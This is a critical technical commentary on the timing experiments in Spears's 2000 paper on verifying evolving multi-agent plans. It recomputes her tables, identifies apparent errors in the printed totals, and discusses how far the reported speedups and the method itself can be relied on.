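Worst-case formulas can predict actual running times poorly, so Spears also timed her programs. She wrote them in C and ran them on a Sun Ultra 10, a desktop workstation of the late 1990s. Each run used three randomly generated plans of 25 or 45 states, with 12 joint actions. She tested five Invariance and five Response properties, with six runs for each, so every average covers 30 runs. She gave the procedures she compared the same plans and the same change. She left out dense plans of 65 states because timing them accurately would have occupied a processor for too long.

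Spears made sure that every plan passed before the change by entering 0 in every table column for a forbidden joint action or, for Response properties, a trigger. The Response plans passed because no trigger could occur in them.

In the first experiment, each agent kept its own plan, and one randomly chosen entry in one agent's table changed to a random next state. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, to update the joint table and search it. Each total is the sum of the times Spears reports separately for the two steps.

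| Property and plan size | Rebuild, full search | Update, full search | Update, partial search | Gain from updating and partial search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance, 25 states | 56.5 | 24.0 | 0.38 | 151-fold |
| Invariance, 45 states | 404.6 | 206.9 | 1.15 | 353-fold |
| Response, 25 states | 121.3 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 13-fold |
| Response, 45 states | 770.9 | 179.2 | 92.6 | 8-fold |

Several of the printed totals differ from these sums. For the full Invariance check with 25 states, the parts are 0.031594 and 0.024877 seconds, which add up to 0.056471, but the printed total is 0.340817. Adding 0.31594 instead of 0.031594 gives exactly that total, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. For the partial Invariance check with 45 states, the printed total is 0.001762 seconds instead of 0.001145. The difference is exactly the time for updating the table, which was apparently counted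 twice. The printed Response totals contain smaller errors. The largest is for updating followed by a full search with 25 states, where the parts add up to 0.021596 seconds but the printed total is 0.024798.

Together, the two Invariance errors reverse the trend in the gain. Based on the printed totals, the gain would fall from about 909-fold with 25 states to 230-fold with 45, which would suggest that the method becomes less advantageous as plans grow. With both errors corrected, the gain rises from 151-fold to 353-fold.

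The separate timings help to explain that rise. Going from 25 to 45 states multiplies the number of joint states by 5.8 but the number of entries to update by only 3.2. The update and partial search times both grew about threefold, so the partial Invariance search seems to have done little more than visit the restart states, presumably because the marks from the earlier search stopped it almost at once.

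For Response properties, the program has to clear those marks, and the search itself sped up much less. It was 2.7 times as fast as a full search with 25 states and twice as fast with 45. Checking was 8 times as fast overall, and about 86 per cent of the time saved came from not rebuilding the joint table. On these figures, the advantage for Response shrinks as plans grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

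Spears found all the gains in this experiment statistically significant, but the experiment's design limits what can be concluded from them. None of the changes caused a violation. She attributes this to the particular random plans, but the way she prepared them could also explain it. If all three agents' tables had zeros in the forbidden and trigger columns, as her description suggests, no single change could have caused a violation, because the other two agents would still rule out the joint action. The experiment would then have timed only changes that were certain to pass.

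Spears also timed Response checking in its fastest case. Without a trigger, the search never reaches a bad state, so it never starts a nested search. This probably explains why her prediction was wrong. She had expected the search designed specifically for Invariance to be faster than the general one for Response, but with 45 states the full Invariance search took 212 milliseconds and the general one took 183.

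### Where the half-billion-fold speedup comes from

The largest speedup in the 2000 paper comes from a second experiment, in which the agents shared one plan and the change was a generalisation. Spears made the change directly in the joint table, allowing the team to take a joint action in a state where it previously could not. The average times, now in seconds, were as follows.

| Property and plan size | Full check | Partial search | Quick test |
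|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance, 25 states | 0.0235 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Invariance, 45 states | 0.2051 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| Response, 25 states | 96.6 | 94.7 | 0.000007 |
| Response, 45 states | 2,870.8 | 2,423.6 | 0.000006 |

The half-billion-fold speedup is the ratio of 2,870.8 seconds to 0.000006 seconds, or about 480 million. It applies only to the quick test for generalisation, with a shared plan of this size and a Response property. The ratio is approximate because the quick times have only one significant digit.

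Most of this ratio reflects how slow the full check was. Generalisation could add triggers to plans that had none, and an unanswered trigger can lead to a very large number of bad cycles. The full check found an average of 12,553 errors per run with 45 states and 3,569 with 25. The program ran a nested search for each error and continued until it had found them all. The quick test only decides whether to accept the change. A full check could decide this too if it stopped at the first error, and for plans that failed, that would probably have taken far less time than the averages reported for the full check.

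Individual runs also differed greatly from the averages. With 45 states, the quick test averaged 0.73 rejections per run, which implies that it accepted the change in 8 of the 30 runs. In those 8 runs the plan still had no triggers after the change, so the full check needed no nested searches. Building the table took about 0.7 seconds, and a full search without triggers took about 0.18 seconds in the first experiment. The speedup for a change that the quick test accepts is therefore closer to 150,000-fold, and it doesn't depend on how many errors a full check would have listed.

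The quick test was also often wrong. Spears reports that 33 per cent of its predictions were false alarms with 25 states and 50 per cent with 45. If these percentages refer to all 30 runs, the test was wrong in 10 of its 22 rejections with 25 states and in 15 of 22, more than two thirds, with 45. Thirty runs are too few to show that the false-alarm rate rises with plan size.

Spears answers that the quick test's speed makes up for much of this. In the time it takes to fully check one change, an agent could run the quick test on many changes until one passed. This works if the agent has many acceptable alternatives, but not if it needs a new trigger, because the quick test never allows one.

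Running the partial search after each rejection would lift that ban, but in this experiment the partial search saved almost no time. It was 1.02 times as fast as the full check with 25 states and 1.18 times as fast with 45, and neither difference was statistically significant. It found the same errors as the full check and had to run the same nested searches for them. It raised no false alarms, so running it after each rejection would be accurate, but 22 of the 30 changes would have required this slow search.

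For Invariance properties, Spears found no noticeable difference in speed between the partial search and the quick test. With 45 states, the partial search was about 68,000 times as fast as the full check, and the quick test was about 100,000 times as fast. An agent that has to keep only Invariance properties therefore gains little from a special test for generalisation.

### Costs that remain

Spears also implemented the rovers and the lander as agents that evolve separate plans. She reports significant speedups from combining the safe operators with the partial checks, but gives no figures. In another application, two agents played a board game and one evolved its strategy, while the program checked for a certain kind of cyclic behaviour on the board. The plans, learning operators and property differed somewhat from those in the paper, and she took the early results as a sign that the method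 could carry over to other problems.

Spears left open whether to check several changes one by one or all together, but her timings give a rough answer. For separate plans of 45 states, a series of partial checks would take less time than one full check for up to about 350 changes with an Invariance property, but only up to 8 with a Response property. Even when checking one by one is faster, it may not work, because the plan may violate the property partway through a set of changes that is safe as a whole.

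The method also cannot handle deadlines, such as a requirement that L receive within ten steps of F's delivery. Spears suggested extending it to timed automata, which can measure how long a system has been waiting. The negated-property automaton could also encode a deadline counted in the model's own time steps, with an extra state for each step of waiting. But for three 45-state agents, each extra state would add 91,125 rows to the joint table.

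The method also can't handle probabilistic plans. Its automata record which actions an agent may take but not how likely it is to take them, so a very unlikely violation counts the same as a frequent one. An agent may then give up a useful change because of a violation that would almost never happen. Spears hoped to extend her results to stochastic automata, which assign probabilities to transitions.

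None of her algorithms removes the exponential growth in the number of joint states. The safe operators avoid it for the changes they cover. For other changes by agents with separate plans, the checking agent has to update a table that grows with each agent that joins. Spears saw symbolic model checking as a possible remedy. It represents whole sets of states by compact formulas, called binary decision diagrams, so it doesn't have to visit every state. It could be dramatically faster in some cases, but she knew of no work at the time that applied it to adaptive systems.
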